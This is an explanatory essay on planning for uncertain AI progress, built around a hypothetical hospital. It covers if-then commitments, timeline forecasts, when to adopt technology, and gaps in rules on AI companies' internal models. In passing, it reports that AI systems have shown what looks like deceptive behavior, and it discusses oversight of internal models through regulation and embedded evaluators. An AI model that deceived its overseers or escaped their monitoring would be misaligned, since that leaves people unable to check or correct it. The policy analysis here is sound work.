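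AI companies have adopted triggers for their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a specific dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. In the essay's main example, the model can guide a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The protections are safeguards that a determined user could not get around and security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can agree on such a promise, because the developer has to do little until the capability is close.

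Karnofsky (2024) noted in December of that year that both industry leaders and governments were interested in these commitments. A writer on LessWrong was less satisfied. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions under which people in 2020 might have promised to pause development, such as showing what looks like deceptive behavior. A trigger has little effect if the people who set it can explain it away when it fires. (How well companies have kept the promises they did make is a separate matter.)

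Developers usually test for a dangerous capability with tasks easier than the real one, which leaves a buffer if they act when a model comes close. An outsider needs a larger buffer, because a trigger based on public releases fires late by the release lag. Suppose the hospital wants a team that can install emergency software repairs at any hour, and needs six months to recruit it. It expects dangerous flaws to be found much faster once any model, released or not, can do 100-hour tasks, since security researchers and thieves might use such a model before the public can. With a release lag of 3.45 months, if the hospital set its trigger at 100 hours for public models, the team would be ready 9.45 months too late. The table shows how much lower the hospital would have to set the trigger.

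| What the trigger allows for | Public task time horizon if capability doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| The release lag | 51 hours | 26 hours |
| The release lag and six months of recruiting | 16 hours | 2.6 hours |

Each figure is 100 divided by 2^(*t*/*d*), where *t* is the time the trigger allows for and *d* is the doubling time. Public models have reached 27 hours, so on these assumptions the 16-hour trigger would already have been met, and the hospital should be recruiting now. If it had set the trigger at 16 hours and the pace had then doubled without notice, it would have had about five weeks of warning for a job that takes six months.

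The hospital could depend less on the trigger by paying an outside firm to be on call, which would shorten the six months. It could also watch for signs that appear before a public release, such as the test scores that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview while the model was not on general sale. A rise in the number of emergency fixes that software makers issue each month would be another early sign, because it would reflect what attackers and defenders can do, including with any unreleased models they use.

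Early signals are often less reliable, though. Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and a company's remarks about its unreleased models may be neither. Haasnoot and colleagues found a similar difficulty with rivers, where peak flows vary so much from year to year that it takes a long time to detect climate change in them, whereas sea level rises slowly enough to track. A single surprising AI benchmark score, like one year's peak flow, may not indicate a trend. Planners who wait for a clear trend will act late, but they will often act needlessly if they respond to every surprise. The sensible compromise is an inexpensive first response. The hospital could get quotes from outside firms after one surprising result, and hire staff only if other evidence agreed.

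### Planning with a wide range of dates

An organization can use triggers to decide when to start a prepared action, but not how to divide its effort between projects that produce results soon and projects that take years. The philosopher Toby Ord addresses that question in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He estimates when AI will become transformative, meaning roughly that it doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80 percent chance that it is between three and 100 years away.

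Ord has two reasons for using such a wide range of dates. Informed people disagree, and it would be overconfident to assume that everyone with a different view is mistaken. Many forecasters are also very uncertain. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, yet gave it only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran past 2050. Ord divided this distribution by US presidential terms and found that the next term was the most likely but had only a 35 percent chance, so someone who prepared for that term alone would probably be preparing for the wrong one.

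According to Forethought, officials tend to mishandle this uncertainty in two ways. They may pick whichever credible date they like best, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and plans for no eruption. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably not happen until it is too late to do much.

Ord recommends putting more effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if the book would be worthless after that, it keeps 80 percent of its expected value. In general, a project worth *V* if it finishes in time has an expected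 value of *V*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that transformative AI arrives first. At *p* = 0.2, a slow project is better than a quick one if it is worth more than 1.25 times as much. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

The argument depends on *p*. METR's report on Anthropic has since led some forecasters to expect AI that can replace human researchers sooner than they did before. Ord's milestone is different, but someone who raised *p* to 0.5 because of such news would need a slow project to be worth twice as much as a quick one. Ord's successes, including a book and a charitable organization he helped found in 2009, show that slow projects can succeed, but not how often.

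Late arrival would also change the conditions a plan has to work under. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might make better chips, and the public might demand much stricter regulation. A plan tailored to today's companies and politicians could fail even if the planner guessed the arrival date correctly. This gives the hospital a reason to design rooms for many kinds of work rather than for one vendor's product.

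### Futures nobody listed, and what robustness costs

Critics of these methods point out that planners can prepare only for futures they have thought of. Dewar imagines American officers in 1940 dismissing the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. Planners can also notice a change and decide it doesn't concern them. According to Dewar and colleagues, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, treated it as a curiosity, and lost their dominance of the market to Japanese companies. A team that based its AI scenarios in 2024 on the median views of published researchers would have left out a future in which AI solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2026.

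Leaving out one future can change which plan looks robust. Suppose the hospital adds a future in which progress is so fast that even a half-size department stands mostly empty, and the payoffs are −12 for building in full, 5 for waiting and −4 for building in stages. The regrets in that future are 17, 0 and 9. The worst regret of building in stages rises from 3 to 9, while that of waiting stays at 8, so waiting replaces building in stages as the plan with the smallest worst regret.

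Dewar concedes that no planner can list every way a plan might fail, and aims only to reduce the number of avoidable surprises. Some precautions also work against dangers that nobody has identified. The Carnegie Endowment essay cites protecting a model from theft, which helps against many kinds of misuse. The hospital's convertible offices would be useful in a pandemic, as well as if AI took over the work of its records department. Robust decision making also helps, because a computer can find bad combinations that people would not think to try. But the computer can vary only the quantities that someone has put into the model, so the method protects better against unexpected combinations than against wholly new events.

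The other common objection is that robustness costs money. If progress is slow, building in stages earns the hospital $3 million less than building in full. If the chances of slow, trend and fast progress are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the staged plan's expected payoff is $0.7 million lower than that of building in full. Choosing by worst regret can be especially wasteful because it ignores how likely each future is. If the chances were 69, 30 and 1 percent, building in stages would still have the smallest worst regret, but its expected payoff would be about $1.7 million lower.

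Defenders can fairly compare this cost to an insurance premium, which people don't consider wasted just because the house didn't burn down. But people also decline insurance that costs too much for the risk. A planner can use regret to find plans worth considering, then use rough probabilities to decide whether the protection is worth its cost. The hospital should build in full if it can justify putting the chance of fast progress well below 16 percent. That is hard to justify because most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI.

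Planning also takes time. Wack's team found that making four scenarios as detailed as Shell's normal plan would have almost quadrupled the team's work, and Mollick, who teaches scenario planning, says it usually takes people a long time to learn. A small organization can do less. Dewar and colleagues allow planners to stop after any of their five steps, and the last step, imagining each failure in detail and planning for it, is likely to take the most work. After the first two steps, the hospital would have a list of the assumptions behind its building and the events that could overturn them.

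## Shorter and later commitments

A robust plan reduces the harm a bad forecast can do. An organization can also arrange its decisions so that it needs less forecasting. It can shorten its commitments until each covers only a period it can forecast, as the hospital does with its monthly contract, or postpone a decision until it knows more. Both approaches have drawbacks, and economists and astronomers have worked out when postponing is worthwhile.

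### Why expected improvements delay purchases

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that firms deciding whether to buy a new technology consider how soon and how much it will improve, as well as what it can do now. According to *On technological expectations* (1983), a later printing of his essay, turning down a profitable machine often makes sense given what the firm expects, even if it looks irrational to an observer who assumes that nothing better is coming. Weiss (1994) tested the argument on real adoption decisions in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* and found support for it.

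Balcer and Lippman's *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984) turned the idea into a rule for a firm that sees a technology improve from time to time and must decide whether to buy the best version now or wait. The firm should buy once its equipment falls far enough behind the best available. Balcer and Lippman also found that a firm may do well to buy a version it had earlier rejected if enough time passes without anything better appearing, because a long gap can be a sign that the next improvement is far off.

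Outsiders cannot easily apply this second result to AI. If no better model goes on sale for six months, progress may have stalled, or companies may be using better models internally. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 could produce such a gap without any slowdown in research. A hospital that signed a long contract because of the gap might regret it when releases resumed.

Waits of this kind can be long. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949, but no major US producer adopted it until 1964, according to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of economic research. The furnace made up 12 percent of US steel capacity in 1968 and 80 percent by 1980. In one model from the survey, the delay occurs because firms wait for the technology to mature. Waiting may have been sensible in 1950, but it is harder to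 defend for the firms that were still waiting in 1968.

### How long to wait

In 1999 a group of astronomers at the University of Arizona asked when someone with a very long calculation should buy a computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the buyer purchases one computer and uses it until the calculation is finished. (A footnote admits that the paper took two days to write, but the mathematics is sound.)

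Suppose a job would take *T* months at today's speed, and speed doubles every *D* months. If the buyer waits *w* months before starting, the job ends after

*w* + *T* × 2^(−*w*/*D*) months.

The first term grows by a month for every month of waiting. The second shrinks, at first by *T* × ln 2/*D* for each month of waiting. Waiting therefore pays only if *T* is greater than *D*/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. For Moore's law the threshold is 26 months, and anyone with a shorter calculation should start immediately. For a longer one, setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait,

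*w* = (*D*/ln 2) × ln(*T* × ln 2/*D*).

After that wait, the job takes exactly *D*/ln 2 on the new computer, so the rule never leads to waiting forever. If a calculation would take 41.2 months today, the astronomers could take a year off, buy a new computer, and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than if they had started at once.

Other scientists took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites it, describes a parallel computer built to study stars. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after the computer was finished, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

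Suppose the hospital wants AI to sort and index decades of scanned records, which would take 12 months with today's software. If the software's speed doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold is 5.2 months, so the hospital would finish this longer job sooner by waiting. The best wait is about 4.3 months, and the job is done 9.5 months from now. If the hospital wrongly believes that the doubling time is 7.2 months, it waits only 1.5 months and finishes 10.5 months from now. Misjudging the doubling time by a factor of two therefore delays the job by about a month.

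| Months the hospital waits | Finish if speed doubles every 3.6 months | Finish if it doubles every 7.2 months | Finish if it stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| 4.3 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 16.3 |

The main risk, shown in the last column, is that progress stops and the hospital loses all the time it spent waiting. Misjudging the doubling time does little harm as long as progress continues. A short wait gets more than half of the possible gain and risks much less.

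The rule also assumes that the hospital must do the whole job with what it buys at the start. This was true of a computer in 1999, but a hospital that rents software by the month can switch to faster versions as they appear. If it starts today and always uses the latest version, it finishes after *D* × log₂(1 + *T* × ln 2/*D*) months. This is 6.2 months, more than three months sooner than if it waited the optimal time before buying. The case for waiting depends on the buyer being stuck with its first purchase, so a buyer who can upgrade freely should begin now.

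Several other omissions weaken the case for waiting. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months refers to the length of task a model can do, not to how fast an organization gets work done, which has improved more slowly. People may also have to do part of the job at their own speed. If staff spend four of the hospital's 12 months checking the finished index, better AI can shorten only the other eight. The best wait then falls to 2.2 months and saves less than three weeks overall. Some software is also useful from the first day, so a hospital that waits four months for better note-drafting software has to keep typing notes during that time.

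The most important omission is learning by doing, meaning that people get better at using a technology by using it. A hospital that starts now will find out sooner which records are illegible and which errors matter. The value of starting early depends on how much of this knowledge will still apply to the next AI model. In some of the economic models that Hoppe surveys, skills apply to only one version of a technology. Experience can then slow adoption of the new version, because a firm that is good at using the old one gains less by switching.

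Only some of what users learn about one AI model carries over to the next. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said the team had cut the tool's standing instructions to its newest models by 80 percent. Examples that had helped earlier models made the new ones less creative. But the team keeps and adds to a large set of tests, which it runs on each new model before switching to it. Similarly, the hospital's prompts may be useless in a year, but a few hundred of its own notes with the errors marked would help it judge any future product.

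### Paying to find out first

Waiting is more useful if the organization learns something in the meantime. Suppose the hospital is considering software that checks insurance claims for mistakes. The contract costs $100,000, and the hospital cannot cancel it. The software has a 60 percent chance of working well and saving $160,000, and a 40 percent chance of saving only $20,000. The expected gain from signing now is 0.6 × 160,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 − 100,000, or $4,000.

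The hospital could first run a $10,000 pilot that shows whether the software works on the hospital's own claims. The pilot takes a few months, so even if it succeeds, the software will save only $145,000. But the hospital signs only if the pilot succeeds, so its expected gain is 0.6 × (145,000 − 100,000) − 10,000, or $17,000. The pilot would be worth running at any price up to $23,000. That sum is the option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with more information.

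A pilot is most useful when the hospital is unsure. If it thinks the chance of success is above about 74 percent, it should skip the pilot and sign. Below about 22 percent, it should neither sign nor run the pilot, because the pilot would probably cost more than it gained. According to Hoppe, the economist Kevin McCardle found the same pattern of two thresholds in a more general model in 1985. Because of the lower threshold, a hospital that starts out too skeptical won't run the pilot and so won't learn that the software would have paid for itself.

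Real pilot results are also sometimes wrong. If this pilot's result were right only four times in five, whether or not the software worked, the expected gain would fall from $17,000 to $5,200, barely more than from signing at once. With AI, a result can go out of date within months, since a product that fails in March may pass in September with a new model. The hospital should therefore keep its test cases so that it can repeat the pilot cheaply.

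An organization can learn even more cheaply by letting another adopt first. In one model that Hoppe describes, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals the technology's quality to all the others, so each firm prefers to wait, and possibly none ever adopts it. But if the first adopter can take customers from its rivals, firms may rush to adopt until they have competed away the advantage of being first. Waiting for others' results is therefore safer for a hospital with no rival nearby than for a software company, which may lose its market in the meantime.

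### How AI product teams plan

Teams that build products on AI models have had to plan over unusually short periods. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, advises founders to build for the model that will exist in six months, according to Versolexis' transcript of an interview on the *Light Cone* podcast. Claude Code wrote only about 10 percent of Cherny's own code when Anthropic first released it to the public in February 2025. The team had bet, correctly, that models would get better at programming.

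Cherny's reasoning resembles the waiting rule. A team can write extra software around a model to make up for its weaknesses, which Cherny estimates improves performance by perhaps 10 to 20 percent. The next model then wipes out the gain, so the team must either rebuild the software or wait and get the improvement without that work. Claude Code stayed a plain text program partly because the team could not think of an interface that would still be relevant in six months.

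*Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles* (Hiller, 2026) summarizes the view of Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, that what is possible at the start of a project no longer predicts what will be possible at the end. Wu's team replaced its long-term roadmaps with "side quests", short experiments in which anyone can build a working prototype in an afternoon, and it reconsiders existing features whenever a new model comes out. Claude Code's to-do lists and desktop version began as side quests. Wu told Willison that the time from having an idea to building it had fallen to perhaps a week, from six to twelve months.

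A team with short schedules can still have a longer-term view. Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* reports that Cherny sets a vision three to six months ahead, and Wu works out how to get there. OpenAI's Codex team, which makes a competing programming tool, plans concrete milestones up to eight weeks ahead and keeps a long-term picture of where models are going. *How OpenAI's Codex Team Builds with Codex* (Yang, 2026) reports that the team avoids roadmaps of six to twelve months because they keep changing.

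Tara Seshan, who leads product for Codex and ChatGPT Work at OpenAI, recommends building for models two to three months away. In an interview remark that Rachitsky (2026) posted, she warned that teams fail if they build either for today's models or for the models they expect in a year.

These teams have two advantages that most organizations lack. The first is inside knowledge. Wu said that Anthropic's product staff often meet with colleagues to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, told LinearB that because OpenAI trains its own models, the team knows a needed improvement will arrive in three or six months and can decide not to work around the problem. If the release lag is about three and a half months, a model that will go on sale in two or three months already exists. Following Seshan's advice may therefore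 require very little forecasting at OpenAI but much more elsewhere.

The second advantage is that they can reverse most decisions easily. Cherny said that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier. Anthropic tries new features on its own employees and releases only those that people keep using, so a bad idea usually wastes only a few days. Even this team moves slowly where mistakes are more serious. It took more than six months to trust automated code review enough to let some changes through without a human reviewer, and people still check the most critical ones. A hospital that wanted software to approve prescriptions would have more in common with the code review project than with a quick feature experiment.

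Some outsiders follow similar advice. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that Ramp tries to build for what will be available in three to six months. Ramp has repeatedly removed software it wrote to compensate for a model's weaknesses, because later models made it unnecessary. But Sengottuvelu adds that the product also has to work today, or there would be no business. Anthropic published this customer story on its website and was unlikely to feature a company whose bet had failed.

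Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, is less confident. In his column *The age of post-processable velocity* (2026), he called a board discussion of the next six months "pure fantasy" and said he could see ahead with confidence for six weeks at most. He recommends rethinking priorities and tools every month and choosing moves that do not depend on being right about the distant future. The six-week figure is one executive's impression, and it covers the whole business rather than AI alone. The column also advertises a book due five weeks later, which must have taken much longer than that to write and publish, so even someone who can see only six weeks ahead makes longer commitments when the work requires them.

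### Relying on a capability that does not exist yet

An organization that builds for a future model has to predict the kind of progress correctly as well as the pace. When Alex Embiricos, the Codex product lead, joined OpenAI, he expected that within a year AI agents would work alongside people by watching their screens. He was "completely wrong", according to Stellar Moments. Progress with images and video was slower than he expected, and the useful agents worked through code and text. If someone inside OpenAI can misjudge which abilities will arrive, a customer has little reason to be confident in its own predictions.

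Misjudging the pace of progress can also be serious. Suppose a small company builds a product that needs a model about three times as capable as today's best. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that model will be on sale in about six months. If the doubling time lengthens to 7.2 months, the wait will be about a year, and a company with nine months of cash will run out of money first. Cherny's bet could have failed too, but Anthropic had other products to sell while it waited.

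As AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Head of Claude Code Product* points out, Wu's philosophy is easier to hold at a company that makes the models. For a company that builds on someone else's models, improvement is also risky, because a better model might make its workarounds, or even its whole product, unnecessary.

A buyer can leave most of this risk to the vendor. The hospital could refuse to pay for any feature until it passes a test on the hospital's own notes, and judge whether the software is worth its price on its current features alone. The hospital would miss some good bargains this way, but it would avoid dismissing its typists for a feature the vendor had only promised.

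### Suppliers that can be replaced

A monthly contract lets the hospital stop paying at the end of any month, but the hospital may still depend on the software. If staff need six months to move to another product, the hospital is committed for close to six months.

In 2026, the Trump administration sought to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow all lawful uses of its models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that some officials were working to phase out those models over six months, while others were trying to give more agencies access to Anthropic's newest one. Even a customer determined to leave would therefore need half a year to do so. Insiders told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Claude's comeback path*, that other companies' models could need months to come close to Anthropic's for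 military work. A customer may thus have a second supplier available and still lose considerable capability by switching.

Preparing to switch can be worth a lot even if the organization never has a dispute. With an adoption lag of 24 months, the hospital paid less by signing for five years at $600,000 than by paying monthly, which would have totaled $654,000. If it could cut the lag to 12 months, it would pay the old price for 34 months instead of 46, and the monthly payments would total $546,000. It could spend up to $54,000 on switching faster and still pay no more than under the long contract. The money might go toward exporting its records in a standard format, keeping a set of test notes, and approving a second product in advance.

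Switching also matters because developers retire old models. A five-year contract may fix the price of a service but not the model behind it. If a vendor gives two months' notice and the hospital needs three months to test a replacement, it must spend a month either without the software or with a model it has not finished checking. Wu's team keeps its tests ready so that it can replace an old model as soon as a new one passes. The hospital can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the model.

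Short commitments can also discourage vendors and staff from putting effort into working with an organization, a drawback that the contract price does not reflect. A vendor that might lose the hospital next month has little reason to adapt its software to the hospital's forms. Staff on short contracts likewise gain little by learning procedures they may soon leave behind.

### Decisions that cannot be shortened

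Some commitments take years because of the work involved, and no contract can shorten them. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia received their licenses in 2012, and the second of them began commercial operation in 2024. A doctor in the United States usually spends four years in medical school and at least three more in hospital training. The US government chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

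Postponing such a decision helps less than the waiting rule might suggest, because the rule applies to jobs that get faster as technology improves, and better AI may do little to speed up pouring concrete or training a surgeon. Waiting also doesn't shorten the forecast. If a power plant takes ten years to build, the company must estimate demand at least ten years ahead, whether it decides this year or next. Another year of data might show whether data centers were using as much electricity as expected, but the company would still be forecasting far beyond its predictability limit, and its customers would get their power a year later.

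A student who puts off medical school for three years to see what AI does to medicine will still face at least seven years of training, and will qualify three years later. A shorter course would reduce the risk of training for a job that disappears, but it would also rule out medicine. The student can keep some choices open by taking subjects that several careers require and choosing a specialty late. This shortens the commitment to a specialty but not the time it takes to become a doctor.

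The best remaining approach is often to separate the parts of a decision that must last from those that need not. An air force has to choose an airframe decades ahead, but it can require computers that technicians can replace and software that any qualified company can update. For a small fraction of the cost of a plant, a power company can buy land and apply for a grid connection before deciding what to build there. The hospital can build its records department in stages and rent the software by the month.

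## The case for disclosure and outside access

In all its planning so far, from renting software by the month to building in stages, the hospital has assumed that the laboratories will keep their work secret. But governments can decide how much of an industry's work outsiders may see. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. AI companies, by contrast, have to disclose little to outsiders until they release a model.

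Kwon and Casper think this leaves out the most important stage, because internal use precedes and shapes public products. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If so, a hospital that studies released models sees the results of choices the company made months earlier.

### How internal models escape the rules

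Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three recurring gaps.

Current and proposed AI laws do not clearly cover models used only inside the companies that develop them. The federal bill would ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The EU's act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" but exempts those built solely for scientific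 research. Kwon and Casper doubt that speeding up commercial AI development would qualify for the exemption, though this is untested.

The rules also tend to treat a model as fixed once it has been assessed. A company that sells a model has to keep each version fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January and makes small changes throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, yet if the company considers each change too minor to report, regulators won't find out until the next scheduled summary. The EU Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides which changes are material.

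Governments still lack information about the models developers run internally. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but it would first have to know which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without officials noticing, unless an employee spoke up. New York requires large developers to register, so the state knows which companies to watch, but registration doesn't reveal what models they are running.

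This analysis of legal texts does not show that any company has used one of these gaps. Regulators may also interpret vague words more strictly than companies would like.

### What officials receive

New York has since revised its law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and describes it as closer to California's law than the original was. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and public reports. A federal executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a review of up to 30 days, which developers may decline.

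| Rule | What it delivers about internal models | Who receives it | How often | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same kind of summary | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
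| EU Code of Practice | A general account of safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents; a detailed report only once the model is on the market | The EU's AI Office | After material changes; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Applies to companies that signed it |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | A review lasting up to 30 days | The federal government | When a developer agrees | Voluntary |

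New York is still setting up its system. Its oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on November 10, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September, so the maximum fine for a first violation would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. Kwon and Casper suggest scaling penalties to a company's revenue instead.

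Almost none of this information reaches the hospital. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and they concern catastrophes, not how well a model drafts clinical notes. Both states also require developers to publish a report on each new model, but only when they make the model available to others. Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

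Supporters of these laws can reply that officials are able to pass on what they learn. SB 53 lets California's emergency office send reports to other state agencies, so a health department could in principle warn hospitals that progress had sped up. Officials could also publish a combined figure for all companies, such as how far the best internal models are ahead of the best public ones. But they would need better data first. Kwon and Casper note that both states ask for summaries instead of the underlying test results, and that neither law gives officials a way to check the summaries.

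### What a planner would want companies to publish

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, lists 15 questions for developers. Most concern safety, but four could help a planner.

The most direct disclosure is internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks related to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. An outsider could add the newest internal models' scores to the public trend and see whether the pace had changed. Charnock and colleagues warn that the best models may be close to the top of both tests, which would make further progress hard to see. The hospital would still have to guess what a better programming score meant for clinical notes.

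Another question is how a developer's internal models differ from its public ones in important areas, such as whether they are much better at hacking. The developer could answer in a sentence or two, and a hospital could act on the answer without understanding benchmarks. The developer could also say whether the models it sells are distilled versions of its internal ones, which would show whether the public trend came from weaker copies.

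Charnock and colleagues also ask what share of a company's internal inference (the computing it uses to run finished models for its own purposes) goes to models doing research and other sensitive work. A rising share might mean that AI was taking over more of the research. But the figure leaves out training and the computing that serves customers, so it would not show a company moving chips from customers to research. It also counts public models that do sensitive work, because the paper treats those as internally deployed, so a planner estimating the hidden lead would want a separate figure for unreleased models.

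Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four disclosures because they offer significant benefits with little burden on companies. Only one, the difference between internal and public models, is about capabilities. They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority. That ranking makes sense for judging safety, but planners probably need this information most, because without dates of first use, outsiders cannot tell whether the lag between internal use and public release is growing. Disclosing those dates would also reveal very little to competitors about how a company built its models.

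Companies publish some internal figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Outsiders could not have learned this any other way, but it is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Developers elsewhere have written far more code with AI, but their output of finished software has grown much less. Anthropic also chose which figure to publish. Amodei acknowledged the same kind of selection in the company's long safety reports, writing in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

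### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic responded by giving outside evaluators permanent access in September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring such access by law and wrote that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

Under the proposal, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models. Every frontier company would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee so they could check that its safety practices worked as described. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports all three measures but argues that the essay does not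 go far enough.

These measures would narrow the gaps that Kwon and Casper found. The proposal explicitly covers internal use, and an evaluator working in the building could notice an unreported model, or one that had changed since its last assessment. But the evaluators would judge safety, and none of the three measures requires them to tell the public how fast capabilities are rising.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This could help planners even if they learned nothing new. If the release lag is 15 weeks (105 days) and the waiting period starts on the first day of internal use, the model could speed up research for only 15 to 45 days before its public release, instead of 105. Any acceleration would then have less time to build up unseen. Companies could undo this benefit by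 releasing their models later.

The waiting period would also give everyone more time to prepare. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Congress has not adopted the proposals, and Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. If Congress did adopt them, existing state laws might survive, because Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

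The closest federal equivalent for now is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Some of the audits are external, and the White House was considering making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

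The political scientist David Karpf doubts that voluntary monitoring can work. Amodei had compared METR's role at Anthropic to that of bank supervisors, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

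Karpf's objection is stronger for safety than for planning. An evaluator needs the threat of penalties to make a company change its behavior, but can inform outsiders by publishing a conclusion. METR published one after its work at Anthropic, and on November 5 ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the faster pace of development to general readers, so a hospital administrator could have learned of it from the news. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and it has the most reason to do so when the findings are unwelcome.

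### How much further outsiders could see

If the hospital learned immediately what every internal model could do, it could forecast as far ahead as a company employee could, and its forecasts of public models would stay useful for 10.65 months instead of 7.2.

Actual reports would be slower. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If companies disagree about what counts as significant, and only the 90-day rule triggers reports, a model that a company starts using the day after one report would appear in the next, about 15 days before its release. On average, outsiders would learn of a new model 45 days after its first use and 60 days before its release. The hospital's forecasts would stay useful for about 9.2 months on average, and for 7.7 months just before a report was due.

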